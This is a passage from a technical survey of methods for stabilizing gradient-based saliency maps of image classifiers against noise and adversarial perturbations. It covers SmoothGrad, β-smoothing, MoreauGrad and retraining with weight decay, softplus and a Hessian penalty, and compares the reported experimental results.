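For a network with a single unit, g(x) = relu(w·x), Dombrowski and colleagues proved that noise averaging and the softplus swap give the same map. The gradient of this network is w when w·x is positive and zero otherwise, so it is w times a step. If noise ε shifts the input, the unit receives

w·(x − ε) = w·x − ‖w‖ε_w

where ε_w is the component of the noise along w. Noise at right angles to w has no effect. The unit is on whenever ε_w is smaller than w·x/‖w‖, and its average slope is the probability of that event.

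Now let ε_w follow a logistic distribution, whose density is

p(ε) = β / (e^(βε/2) + e^(−βε/2))²

This is the second derivative of softplus from the previous section, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian. A logistic variable stays below t with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βt)). Setting t = w·x/‖w‖ gives

E[∇g(x − ε)] = w / (1 + e^(−(β/‖w‖) w·x))

which is the gradient of a softplus unit with parameter β/‖w‖. The noise has turned the step into a sigmoid.

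The published proof assumes independent logistic noise for every pixel and then treats the component along w as logistic too. That component is a weighted sum of independent logistic variables, which is only approximately logistic, so exact equality requires noise that is logistic along w. Gaussian noise produces a slightly different S-shaped slope, the cumulative normal curve. Dombrowski and colleagues match the two by setting σ = log(2)√(2π)/β ≈ 1.74/β.

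### Why the equivalence stops at one layer

Even within a single layer, reproducing one noise level requires a softplus parameter of β/‖w‖, so units with different weight norms would need different parameters, whereas β-smoothing gives them all the same β.

With a second layer, SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are no longer equivalent, even if all the norms are equal. By the chain rule, the gradient of a deep network contains products of slopes, one from each layer. SmoothGrad averages these products over the noise, whereas β-smoothing smooths each slope before multiplying. The two would agree if the slopes varied independently and each unit received the right input on average. But the same input noise affects every layer, and each softplus unit passes on an output that is too large.

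A chain of n ReLU units, each with weight 1, shows how much SmoothGrad and the softplus copy can differ. The chain is equivalent to one ReLU, because applying ReLU again doesn't change its output. At x = 0, the expected SmoothGrad slope is therefore 1/2 for any n, since half the noise is positive. In the softplus copy, the first unit outputs log(2)/β instead of zero, the second log(3)/β, and so on. The slopes of successive units are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/(n + 1). For 16 layers this is about 0.06, whatever the value of β. In a larger network, different paths pass through units with different inputs, so their contributions can shrink by different factors, which can change the pattern of the map.

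Dombrowski and colleagues stress that their theorem covers only one layer. For deeper networks, they report that both methods give maps that look similar and are much less noisy than the plain gradient.

### The 2F/σ² bound

Blurring also limits how fast the map can change, and the limit doesn't involve the network's weights. Wang and colleagues prove that if |g| is at most F for every possible input, then

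‖∇g_σ(x) − ∇g_σ(x′)‖ ≤ (2F/σ²) · ‖x − x′‖

A number that caps a function's rate of change in this way is a Lipschitz constant. The proof moves both derivatives from g to the Gaussian, which gives the Hessian of the blurred network:

H_σ = (1/σ⁴) E[(εεᵀ − σ²I) g(x + ε)]

The average of εεᵀ is σ²I, and |g| never exceeds F, so each of the two terms contributes at most Fσ². The largest absolute eigenvalue of H_σ is therefore at most 2F/σ², which can serve as H* in the path-length inequality.

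Unlike the corresponding bound for β-smoothing, this bound contains no products of weight norms, which grow rapidly with depth. But F must bound g on every input, including those that are not valid images, because Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large. The raw class scores of a ReLU network generally grow without limit, so the bound is better suited to class probabilities, for which F = 1.

For F = 1, σ = 0.1 and an input change of length 0.1, the bound allows the map to change by (2/0.01) × 0.1 = 20. Moving a single derivative to the Gaussian shows that the smoothed gradient has length at most √(2/π) · F/σ, which is about 8 here. Two such gradients can differ by at most about 16, so the bound of 20 adds no information. The bound helps only for input changes shorter than about 0.8σ.

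Attacks on saliency maps can change the input by much more than that. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 of the pixel range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43. Wang and colleagues also derive a noise level, √(δF/L), above which their upper limit is lower for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient. Here δ is the largest input change and L is the largest gradient norm nearby. Because this compares only upper limits, the maps themselves may behave differently.

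The overlap between noisy images gives a more intuitive limit. SmoothGrad averages the network's gradient over a Gaussian cloud of images around x, and over another around x′. Where the clouds overlap, their contributions cancel in the difference between the two maps. If L is now the largest gradient norm anywhere, the map can change by at most 2L times the share of each cloud that doesn't overlap. For centers σ/10 apart, that share is 4%, so the change is at most 0.08L. For σ = 0.1 and centers 0.43 apart, the share is 97%, so the limit is almost 2L, the most that any two gradients can differ. If SmoothGrad withstands an attack of this size, it must be because the particular network's average gradient happens to be similar in the two clouds.

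### What a finite sample loses

The bound applies to the expected gradient, not to the average of 10 to 50 gradients that users compute. For a fixed set of noise vectors, this average is the gradient of (1/n) Σ g(x + εᵢ), a function with up to n times as many kinks as g, each 1/n as strong. The saliency map therefore still jumps as the input changes, though in smaller steps, and the averaged function's Hessian is still zero almost everywhere.

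Averaging over a finite sample of n noisy inputs also adds random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. With 10 gradients, the error is typically 32% of a single gradient's deviation from the expected map, and with 50 it is 14%.

How much a SmoothGrad map varies between runs depends on how widely the individual gradients scatter. If they typically deviate from the expected map by r times its length, two independent runs on the same image, each with n samples, have a cosine similarity of roughly 1/(1 + r²/n). For r = 5, that is 0.29 with 10 samples, 0.67 with 50 and 0.97 with 800. With 10 or 50 samples, the map therefore changes noticeably from one run to the next even without an attacker.

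Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change beyond 50 samples. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the change on 1,735 ImageNet photographs by comparing maps from 50 samples with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. They found that the pixel values change even though the maps may look stable. Adversarially trained networks gave almost identical maps at every sample size, while the maps from ordinary networks were consistently less similar. In one example, the difference between the maps from 50 and 800 samples was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for its adversarially trained counterpart.

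Randomness also hinders the attacker. If the defender draws fresh noise for each explanation, the attacker can't tune an image to the specific noisy copies used and has to target the expected map over the noise distribution. A defender who reuses a known random seed loses this protection.

### Direct attacks on smoothed maps

Wang and colleagues directly attacked SmoothGrad and their own variant, Uniform Gradient, which replaces the Gaussian noise with noise spread evenly within a radius r of the image. The idea comes from Laplacian smoothing in computer graphics, which evens out a surface by replacing each point with an average of its neighbors. The 2F/σ² proof relies on the derivatives of the Gaussian, so it doesn't apply to Uniform Gradient.

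The experiments used a ResNet-20 network on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and Flower, a set of flower photographs at 64 × 64 pixels, and a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One attack was the top-k attack, and the other followed the 2019 method of imposing a target map while preserving the output. Both ran for 50 steps, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 (out of 255) on the change to any pixel value. Every averaged map used 50 samples. The plain, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient maps were multiplied by the input, so the undefended map is Gradient×Input.

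For each measure, the supplement reports the area under a curve over the logarithm of the pixel limit. Dividing by three, the width of that curve, turns the areas into averages. For the top-k attack they are:

| Images | Measure after the attack | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Top-k score | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
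| CIFAR-10 | Rank correlation | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cosine distance | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Flower | Top-k score | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Flower | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Flower | Cosine distance | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | Top-k score | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | Rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
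| ImageNet | Cosine distance | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A stable map has a high top-k score, a high rank correlation and a low cosine distance. The supplement's formula defines the top-k score as the share of the attacked map's total score that falls on the k pixels ranked highest before the attack, with k = 20, 80 and 1,000 for the three image sets. The supplement labels the Flower row for cosine distance as a second rank correlation, but the row's values fit only a distance.

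On ImageNet, both smoothing methods beat the undefended map on every measure. SmoothGrad roughly halves the cosine distance and nearly doubles the top-k score, and the map's center of gravity moves less than half as far. The results for targeted attacks are almost the same. However, attacks still alter the maps substantially, with a top-k score of 0.46.

On CIFAR-10, the evidence for SmoothGrad is weak. Its cosine distance is only slightly better than that of the undefended map, and its rank correlation is worse. Uniform Gradient has a very high top-k score of 0.98, but its other two scores are almost the same as the undefended map's. A map that kept nearly all its weight on the original top pixels should do better on those two measures, so there is little reason to trust the 0.98 without a replication.

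Wang and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does better on small images and Uniform Gradient on large ones. But they changed the noise settings along with the image size, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. SmoothGrad's σ was 10% of the pixel range on the small images and 20% on ImageNet. Uniform Gradient's radius was 4 out of 255, or under 2% of the range, on the small images and 20% on ImageNet.

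### Attacks carried over from the plain map

Wang and colleagues also report results for the carried-over attacks on 200 ImageNet images mentioned earlier. For the mass-center attack, the cosine distance averaged over the four pixel limits was 0.34 for the attacked map, 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient.

The last two figures are nearly the same as under direct attack. The smoothed maps may resist an attacker who knows about the smoothing as well as one who doesn't, or the direct attacks may have been weak, because they took only 50 steps and each step had to work through an average of 50 noisy gradients. Part of the distance could also be sampling error, since two SmoothGrad maps of the same unaltered image differ. Attacking with more steps and measuring the distance between repeated runs on unaltered images would distinguish these explanations.

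### SmoothGrad against β-smoothing

The 2019 experiments on VGG-16 used longer attacks, and SmoothGrad resisted them about as well as β-smoothing did. Dombrowski and colleagues tested SmoothGrad versions of the gradient and LRP maps, averaging over 10 noisy images.

For the gradient map, SmoothGrad's result is better supported than β-smoothing's, because the attack on the β-smoothed map used fewer steps and a lower learning rate than the attack on the plain gradient. The attack on SmoothGrad used the same 1,500 steps as the attack on the plain gradient and three times its learning rate, although a higher rate isn't always more effective.

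The methods differ far more in how much computation they need than in how robust they are. SmoothGrad needs many passes per map, which also slows down an attacker but doesn't stop one who has enough time.

### Choosing the noise level

The 2F/σ² bound shrinks as σ grows, but a larger σ also makes the map less faithful to the network that made the prediction. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the image's pixel range because it seemed to balance keeping the map sharp with preserving the structure of the original image. They chose this range by eye for one network, Inception v3, and noted that the ideal level depends on the image.

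These noise levels take the copies far from the original image. For an ImageNet photograph with d = 150,528 values and σ = 0.2, the noise nearly always has a Euclidean length close to σ√d, or about 78. An attacker who shifts every value by 16/255 moves the image a distance of only about 24. SmoothGrad therefore averages gradients almost entirely from a distant shell around the image.

Some noisy copies also contain pixel values outside the valid range. With σ = 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of the noisy values for a pixel at 0.9 exceed 1, and half of those for a black pixel are negative. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), a method that adapts the sampling to avoid this, out-of-range samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.62%. Clipping the values would keep the copies valid, but the noise would then depend on the image, and the convolution identity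 would no longer hold exactly.

Bansal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps are highly sensitive to the noise level σ. If two analysts pick different values from the recommended range, they may show a user different explanations of the same prediction. An attacker could also exploit this sensitivity if the explanation tool lets users adjust σ.

The same study raises a doubt about what the cleaner maps describe. As the number of samples grew from 0 (the plain gradient) to 800, the SmoothGrad map of an ordinary ResNet-50 came to resemble the plain gradient map of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The structural similarity between the maps rose by a factor of up to 1.4 on average. The networks have different weights, and their ImageNet accuracy is 75.6% for the ordinary one and 56.3% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging may have removed noise that hid a pattern common to both.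 But a user comparing the maps could wrongly infer that the networks decide in the same way, the misreading Bansal and colleagues warn about.

### MoreauGrad and sparse maps

SmoothGrad gives almost every pixel some score. Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, propose a different way of smoothing that can set most scores to exactly zero. It replaces the network's score g with its Moreau envelope:

g^ρ(x) = min over z of [ g(z) + ‖z − x‖² / (2ρ) ]

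The minimization over images z trades a lower class score against a penalty for distance from x. A larger ρ weakens the penalty. The map is the gradient of g^ρ, which equals (x − z*)/ρ, where z* is the minimizing z. It therefore shows which pixels would have to change, and by how much, to lower the score efficiently. For a single ReLU with weight 1, the envelope replaces the step in the slope with a linear ramp from 0 to 1 over an interval of length ρ, whereas softplus would replace it with a sigmoid.

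For the sparse version, Zhang and Farnia add a penalty η‖z − x‖₁, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute pixel changes. After every gradient step, the algorithm sets any pixel change below a threshold to zero, so pixels with little influence drop out of the map. A group version does the same with blocks of neighboring pixels.

The stability guarantee requires that adding (λ/2)‖x‖² make the score convex (curved upwards everywhere) for some finite λ, and that ρ be smaller than 1/λ. An input change of length δ then changes the map by at most δ/min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ), and the same limit applies to the sparse versions. A ReLU network usually violates the condition because no quadratic term can remove a downward kink. Zhang and Farnia therefore offer a version that first smooths the network with Gaussian noise, which gives λ = L/σ, where L is the largest gradient norm.

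With the best choice of ρ, the guarantee is then 2Lδ/σ. The overlap argument above limits plain SmoothGrad to about 0.8Lδ/σ, so the extra minimization doesn't improve the worst case. It adds sparsity but takes more computation, since every descent step needs its own set of noisy gradients.

MoreauGrad's measured stability looks better than its guarantee. Zhang and Farnia attacked saliency maps on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet with input changes of bounded length, and plotted normalized distance, top-k overlap and structural similarity. They report that MoreauGrad outperformed SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Sparsified SmoothGrad, a SmoothGrad variant with its own certified guarantee. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks had smooth activations, which suit MoreauGrad's condition better than ReLU would. MoreauGrad and SmoothGrad maps were similarly far from the plain gradient,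 so MoreauGrad's greater stability didn't come from a larger departure from that gradient.

### A random-noise test from 2026

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested SmoothGrad with 50 samples and 10% noise on six current ImageNet networks, three convolutional and three transformers. For each of 100 images, they drew 50 random perturbations of at most 0.1 per input value and recorded the largest change in the map. Their comparison does not include the plain gradient.

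The verdict depends on how one measures the change. In absolute terms, SmoothGrad maps moved 5 to 17 times less than Integrated Gradients maps. But a map with smaller numbers also has smaller absolute changes. Relative input stability corrects for this by dividing the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input:

| Network | Largest absolute change: Integrated Gradients | Largest absolute change: SmoothGrad | Relative instability: Integrated Gradients | Relative instability: SmoothGrad |
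|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.687 | 0.139 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| EfficientNet | 0.346 | 0.046 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.902 | 0.113 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | 0.468 | 0.045 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| EVA-02 | 0.656 | 0.044 | 134.2 | 16.8 |
| DeiT3 | 0.641 | 0.038 | 42.1 | 40.3 |

By the relative measure, SmoothGrad is clearly better on ViT-Base and EVA-02, clearly worse on ResNet101, and about equal on the other three. Myana and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad scored lowest of the six methods on all six networks in an insertion test, which tracks the network's confidence as pixels are revealed in order of their saliency.

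## Retraining with weight decay, softplus and a Hessian penalty

β-smoothing and SmoothGrad leave the trained network alone and take the map from a smoothed substitute. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues instead train a new network whose own gradient changes slowly. The network that makes the prediction is then also the one that the map describes. They combine three measures:

- Weight decay shrinks every weight w a little at each training step. The update is w → w − α(∂ℒ₀/∂w + λw), where ℒ₀ is the ordinary training loss, α the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay.
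- Softplus replaces ReLU from the start of training, so the weights adapt to it.
- A Hessian penalty adds ζ‖H‖² to the loss for every training image. The norm is the Frobenius norm, and the number ζ sets the penalty's strength.

All three are meant to lower H*, the largest Hessian norm in the path-length inequality.

### Bounding the Hessian by the weights

Take a fully connected network, in which every unit receives the outputs of all units in the layer before, and let it have L layers. Suppose that the activation's slope never exceeds s₁ in absolute value and its second derivative never exceeds s₂. The paper's first theorem states that

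‖H‖ ≤ s₂ · Σₘ s₁^(L+m−2) · ‖W(1)‖² ⋯ ‖W(m)‖² · ‖W(m+1)‖ ⋯ ‖W(L)‖

where m runs from 1 to L. The proof uses the same chain-rule argument as the theorem on β-smoothing. Softplus has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = β/4.

Unlike β-smoothing, retraining can also change the weights, whose norms are raised to high powers in the curvature bound. If all six layers of a network have the same norm w, the largest term in the bound is w¹², so reducing every norm by 10% cuts that term by 72%.

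### How loose the bound is

The networks in the experiments have six layers of weights, of which four are convolutional (they slide small filters across the image) and two are fully connected. One network, trained with λ = 0.0005 and softplus at β = 10, has an average weight norm of 11.24. If every layer had exactly this norm, the bound would be about 10¹³, but the team measured an average Hessian norm of 92 for this network.

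This comparison is only an illustration, since the theorem covers fully connected networks and the norms of real layers differ. The last layer has no activation, which removes the largest term from the sum and leaves about 10¹². These corrections don't account for the gap of ten or eleven orders of magnitude between the bound and the measured figure. The bound assumes that every unit bends as sharply as it can, and that the direction each layer amplifies most is exactly the one the next layer amplifies most. It also covers all possible inputs, whereas the measured figure is an average over images.

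The bound is still very loose under strong regularization. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.5, the average weight norm is 3.35, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 360,000 against a measured norm of 0.97. Between the two networks, the bound falls by a factor of about 30 million and the measured norm by a factor of 95. The formula correctly predicts which direction to adjust the settings, but a user can't use it to estimate how stable a given network's maps are.

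### Counting kinks in a ReLU network

For ReLU, s₂ is infinite and the bound says nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which counts the kinks on the path from x to x_adv. At each kink one unit switches on or off, and the map changes by at most the product of all the weight norms. For a path along which the output stays constant, the theorem states that

‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖² ≤ Σ_kinks ‖W(1)‖² ⋯ ‖W(L)‖²

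In the two-unit network from the first section, each layer has a squared norm of 2 and the walk crosses two kinks, so the limit is 8. The actual squared change is 2.

The right side depends only on the weights and the number of kinks. The paper goes too far in concluding from this that weight decay "certifiably improves robustness" for ReLU networks too. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from a pixel to the output. Each route contributes the product of its weights if every unit on it is active, and zero otherwise. Between any two inputs, each route's contribution stays the same, appears or disappears. The squared distance between two maps therefore never exceeds ‖W(1)‖² ⋯ ‖W(L)‖², so the number of kinks can be dropped from the bound.

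Only a limit on the size of the maps remains. This limit is the same for two nearly identical images as for two unrelated ones, and it allows the map to turn in any direction. Because users see a normalized map, shrinking all gradients by the same factor would not change what they see. The case for weight decay in ReLU networks therefore depends on measurements.

### Estimating the Hessian penalty

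Computing the whole Hessian takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. Repeating that for every image at every training step is out of the question. The team estimates the norm with a random vector instead:

1. Draw v with d independent entries from the standard normal distribution.
2. Compute the gradient ∇g(x) and take its scalar product with v, which gives a single number.
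3. Differentiate that number with respect to the input. The result is the vector Hv.
4. Square its length.

The average of ‖Hv‖² over all v is exactly the squared Frobenius norm:

E‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ E[vⱼvₖ] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖²

because E[vⱼvₖ] is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. The estimate costs two backward passes, whatever the size of the image, and training needs a further one to learn how the weights affect the penalty. With one random vector per image, the estimated norm deviates from the true one by about 6%, and averaging over a batch of images reduces the error further. The team therefore draws a single vector.

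*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses weight decay and this penalty as baselines. It approximates Hv by a finite difference, comparing the gradient at x with the gradient at a point slightly displaced along v. It computes the exact norm only for three tabular datasets, which have few input features.

The penalty needs a smooth activation, because in a ReLU network the estimate is zero at almost every image, which leaves training nothing to reduce. It also penalizes curvature only at the training images, while the path-length inequality needs a low Hessian norm all the way from x to x_adv. Experiments are again needed to show how far the reduction extends beyond the training images.

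### The CIFAR-10 networks

The team trained the same architecture in 145 settings: five strengths of weight decay with ReLU, the same five strengths with softplus at four values of β, and each of those 20 softplus settings with six strengths of the Hessian penalty. Training ran for at most 200 passes through the data. They then added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the saliency maps before and after. The strongest noise in the main experiments, level 0.025, had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. They chose noise levels that would lower accuracy only mildly.

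A selection of the results, with PCC averaged over the test images at noise level 0.025:

| Weight decay λ | Activation | Hessian penalty ζ | Accuracy | PCC | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | none | 85.75% | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | none | 88.63% | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | none | 86.10% | 0.62 | – |
| 0.01 | ReLU | none | 81.41% | 0.64 | – |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | none | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.68 |
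| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 1 | none | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.45 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 88.96% | 0.62 | 35.47 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.68 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 87.61% | 0.83 | 7.27 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.08 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻³ | 84.80% | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.0005 | softplus, β = 10 | 10⁻² | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.41 |

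The paper lists one result per setting, and a few differ widely from those at neighboring settings. For example, accuracy is 64% with λ = 0.01, β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁷, but about 80% both without the penalty and with one ten times as strong. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between two rows therefore mean little.

### What each measure contributes

The Hessian penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Starting from softplus at β = 10 and moderate weight decay, a penalty of 10⁻⁶ raises PCC from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. At 10⁻⁴, PCC reaches 0.88, with accuracy down 2.3 points. The next two steps together add only 0.02 to PCC and lower accuracy by almost four more points. At this noise level PCC levels off at 0.90, although the paper describes it as slowly converging to one.

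Of the three measures, weight decay requires the least computation, adding none to ordinary training. A ReLU network with λ = 0.005 has nearly twice the PCC of the plain network and about the same accuracy. Doubling λ to 0.01 lowers accuracy by almost five points and barely raises PCC.

When the Hessian penalty is present, moderate weight decay no longer makes the maps more stable. With β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶, PCC is 0.73 both with λ = 0.0005 and without weight decay, but accuracy is 88.2% with it and 85.7% without. This supports the paper's advice to combine the measures, because weight decay offsets accuracy lost to the penalty.

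The effect of softplus depends on β and on the strength of the noise. Without weight decay or a Hessian penalty, β = 10 raises PCC from 0.73 to 0.81 at a noise level of 0.005, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 at 0.025. A plausible reason is that softplus rounds each kink over an interval of about 4.4/β in the unit's input, and stronger noise moves the input across that whole interval. With β = 1 the interval is ten times as wide, and PCC at the higher noise level rises to 0.61 with almost no loss of accuracy. In the networks with λ = 0.0005, however, going from β = 10 to β = 1 lowers accuracy by two points. The weakest Hessian penalty gives about the same PCC as β = 1 without lowering accuracy. At ζ = 10⁻⁴, PCC is 0.88 for all four values of β, so softplus is needed only to make the penalty computable, and β = 10 is best because it gives the highest accuracy.

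The team also concluded that the penalty doesn't work merely by shrinking the weights, because the weight norms "decrease only minimally". That understates the decrease for some networks, since the strongest penalty without weight decay lowers the average weight norm from 30 to 17. But the conclusion still holds, because two networks with β = 10 have almost equal weight norms and very different Hessian norms and PCCs. The network trained with weak weight decay (λ = 0.00005) and no penalty has a weight norm of 22.9, a Hessian norm of 299 and a PCC of 0.39. With a penalty of 10⁻⁶ and no weight decay, the weight norm is 22.5, the Hessian norm is 21 and the PCC is 0.73.

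### A smaller Hessian norm doesn't always mean a more stable map

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, object to the Hessian norm as a training target. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.1 shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian to a tenth but leaves the normalized map unchanged. They also trained a small softplus network with an added regularizer that lowered the Hessian norm. The gradients at two neighboring inputs moved closer together, but mainly because both became shorter, and they still pointed in very different directions.

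PCC ignores the scale of the maps, so the gains in the table can't come from shorter gradients alone. The objection nevertheless explains a pattern in the grid that Dombrowski and colleagues don't discuss. These networks all have β = 10 and a penalty of 10⁻⁴:

| Weight decay λ | Hessian norm | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.00005 | 3.29 | 0.90 |
| 0.0005 | 3.08 | 0.88 |
| 0.005 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
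| 0.01 | 1.34 | 0.75 |

The networks with the lowest Hessian norms have the least stable maps, probably because strong weight decay shrinks the gradient even more than the Hessian, and the stability of a normalized map depends on the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient. The paper doesn't report gradient norms, so this explanation is a conjecture, but it supports controlling normalized curvature, as later work does. It also means that Hessian norms alone are not enough to compare two networks.

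### Other explanation methods and other noise

The penalty targets the plain gradient, but the maps of other methods became more stable too. The team compared the plain ReLU network with one that combines all three measures (λ = 0.0005, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶). PCC at noise level 0.025 was:

| Explanation method | Plain network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
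| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The first three methods gain about 0.3 to 0.4. Guided Backpropagation and LRP start closer to 1, and retraining removes roughly three quarters of their remaining distance from it. LRP is more stable on the plain network than the gradient is on the retrained one. This isn't a reason to prefer LRP, because a method that responds weakly to the model will also respond weakly to noise.

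Noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a Gaussian, gave very similar results. The team also tried salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few randomly chosen pixels black or white (three pixels per image at the lowest level). The measures still helped, but softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less. This fits, because the Hessian governs the response to small changes around an image, and turning a pixel black is a large change.

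### The same function with a different β

A smaller β doesn't by itself make a network smoother, because the weights can compensate for it. For any two values β₁ and β₂, softplus satisfies

softplus_β₁(x) = (β₂/β₁) · softplus_β₂((β₁/β₂) x)

This identity turns a trained network with β₁ into one with β₂ that gives the same output for every input. The conversion multiplies the first layer's weights and the biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums) of all layers except the last by β₁/β₂, and multiplies the last layer's weights by β₂/β₁. All other parameters stay the same. For example, a network with β = 10 becomes one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights are ten times as large and whose last-layer weights are a tenth as large, and its maps are exactly as easy to manipulate as before.

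The weight-norm bound is consistent with this. In a network without an activation after the last layer, the first layer's norm is squared in every term of the bound and contributes a factor of 100. The last layer and β each contribute a factor of 1/10, so the bound stays the same. A smaller β lowers the bound only if the weight norms don't grow to compensate, a condition the paper states.

Training did not undo the smoothing in this way, though in principle it could have. At λ = 0.0005, the average weight norm stays between 10.6 and 11.9 for all four values of β, while the Hessian norm falls from 92 at β = 10 to 17 at β = 0.5. Training also distributes the weight norms over the layers differently than an artificial change of β does. The fifth layer has the largest weight norm in every trained network that the team plotted, but not after the artificial change. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude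 that training with a different β produces a fundamentally different network.

The measurements show that training didn't offset a small β by enlarging the first-layer weights, but they don't explain why. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the average norms are just as steady without it (between 27.8 and 30.0). One possible explanation is that training usually starts from random weights of the same size whatever the value of β, and the ordinary loss doesn't reward a sharper function strongly enough to make the first-layer weights grow that much. If so, a different initialization or much longer training could weaken the benefit of a small β.

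### Random noise is the test that suits the penalty best

The 2020 study tested robustness only against random noise. The same group had published a targeted attack the year before but didn't run it on the retrained networks.

The choice matters especially for the Hessian penalty. Weak noise typically changes the map by σ‖H‖, and the penalty lowers the norm ‖H‖. The penalty therefore trains the network to do well on a small-noise version of the test that the team uses to judge it.

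An attack can change the map of a CIFAR-10 image up to about 55 times as much as noise of the same length does, but the estimator's 6% error implies a smaller maximum. From one random v to the next, ‖Hv‖² would vary by about 140% of its average if all the curvature lay in one direction, and by √(2/k) of its average if the curvature were spread evenly over k directions. An error of 6% in the norm means about 12% in its square, which corresponds to k ≈ 140. A step in a direction of strong curvature would then change the map about √(3072/140) ≈ 5 times as much as noise does. If the curvature is spread unevenly, the factor could be as high as about 16. These estimates hold only for small steps, and the paper doesn't say which of its networks it measured the error on. Still, a PCC of 0.88 under noise is compatible with a map that an attacker can change substantially.

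Later evidence on softplus comes from an optimized attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that turned the normalized map furthest, while penalizing any change in the output. The score runs from 0, meaning no change in the map, to 2. It was 0.61 for the ordinary network and 0.10 for the network trained with a smoother activation. Accuracy was 77% for the ordinary network and 75% for the smoother one, a difference within the spread of the results. On a vision transformer, the smoother activation lowered the score less, from 0.11 to 0.07, and reduced accuracy by four points.

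In the same experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with a higher learning rate and no smoothing or penalty also scored 0.10, with 83% accuracy. Training settings can therefore matter as much as the activation, and the 2020 study kept its other settings fixed rather than tuning them. When Mehrpanah and colleagues swapped the activation only after training, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. β-smoothing makes its predictions with the original network but takes its saliency maps from a copy altered in this way.

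Neither weight decay nor the Hessian penalty appears in that comparison. The attacks on feature rankings in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* cover both.

### The price of a new model

Computing a saliency map takes no more computation for a retrained network than for an undefended one. The extra computation is all in training, and only the Hessian penalty adds much. The 2020 paper gives no training times, but Mehrpanah and colleagues measured a roughly fourfold slowdown from a penalty on the length of the input gradient. The Hessian penalty requires one more differentiation, so it probably slows training at least as much.

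The map is faithful in that it is the exact gradient of the network that makes the prediction. If the Hessian norm stays below H*, using this gradient to estimate the score at a distance r from the image gives an error of at most ½H*r², so a smaller H* makes the estimate useful farther from the image.

A saliency map of the retrained network doesn't explain the decisions of the network it replaces. The plain CIFAR-10 network and the one with all three measures differ by 2.5 points in accuracy, so one is right and the other wrong on at least 250 of the 10,000 test images. The number may be much larger, because networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Dombrowski and colleagues don't report how often the networks agree or how similar their maps are on unaltered images. This hardly matters to an organization that is still choosing which model to deploy, because it can train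 with the penalty from the start and explain the model it uses.

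## Penalizing the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian

The Hessian penalty in the previous section lowers the Frobenius norm, which governs how much random noise changes the map. An attacker looks for the direction in which the map changes most. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize only the curvature in that direction, a method they call Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR).

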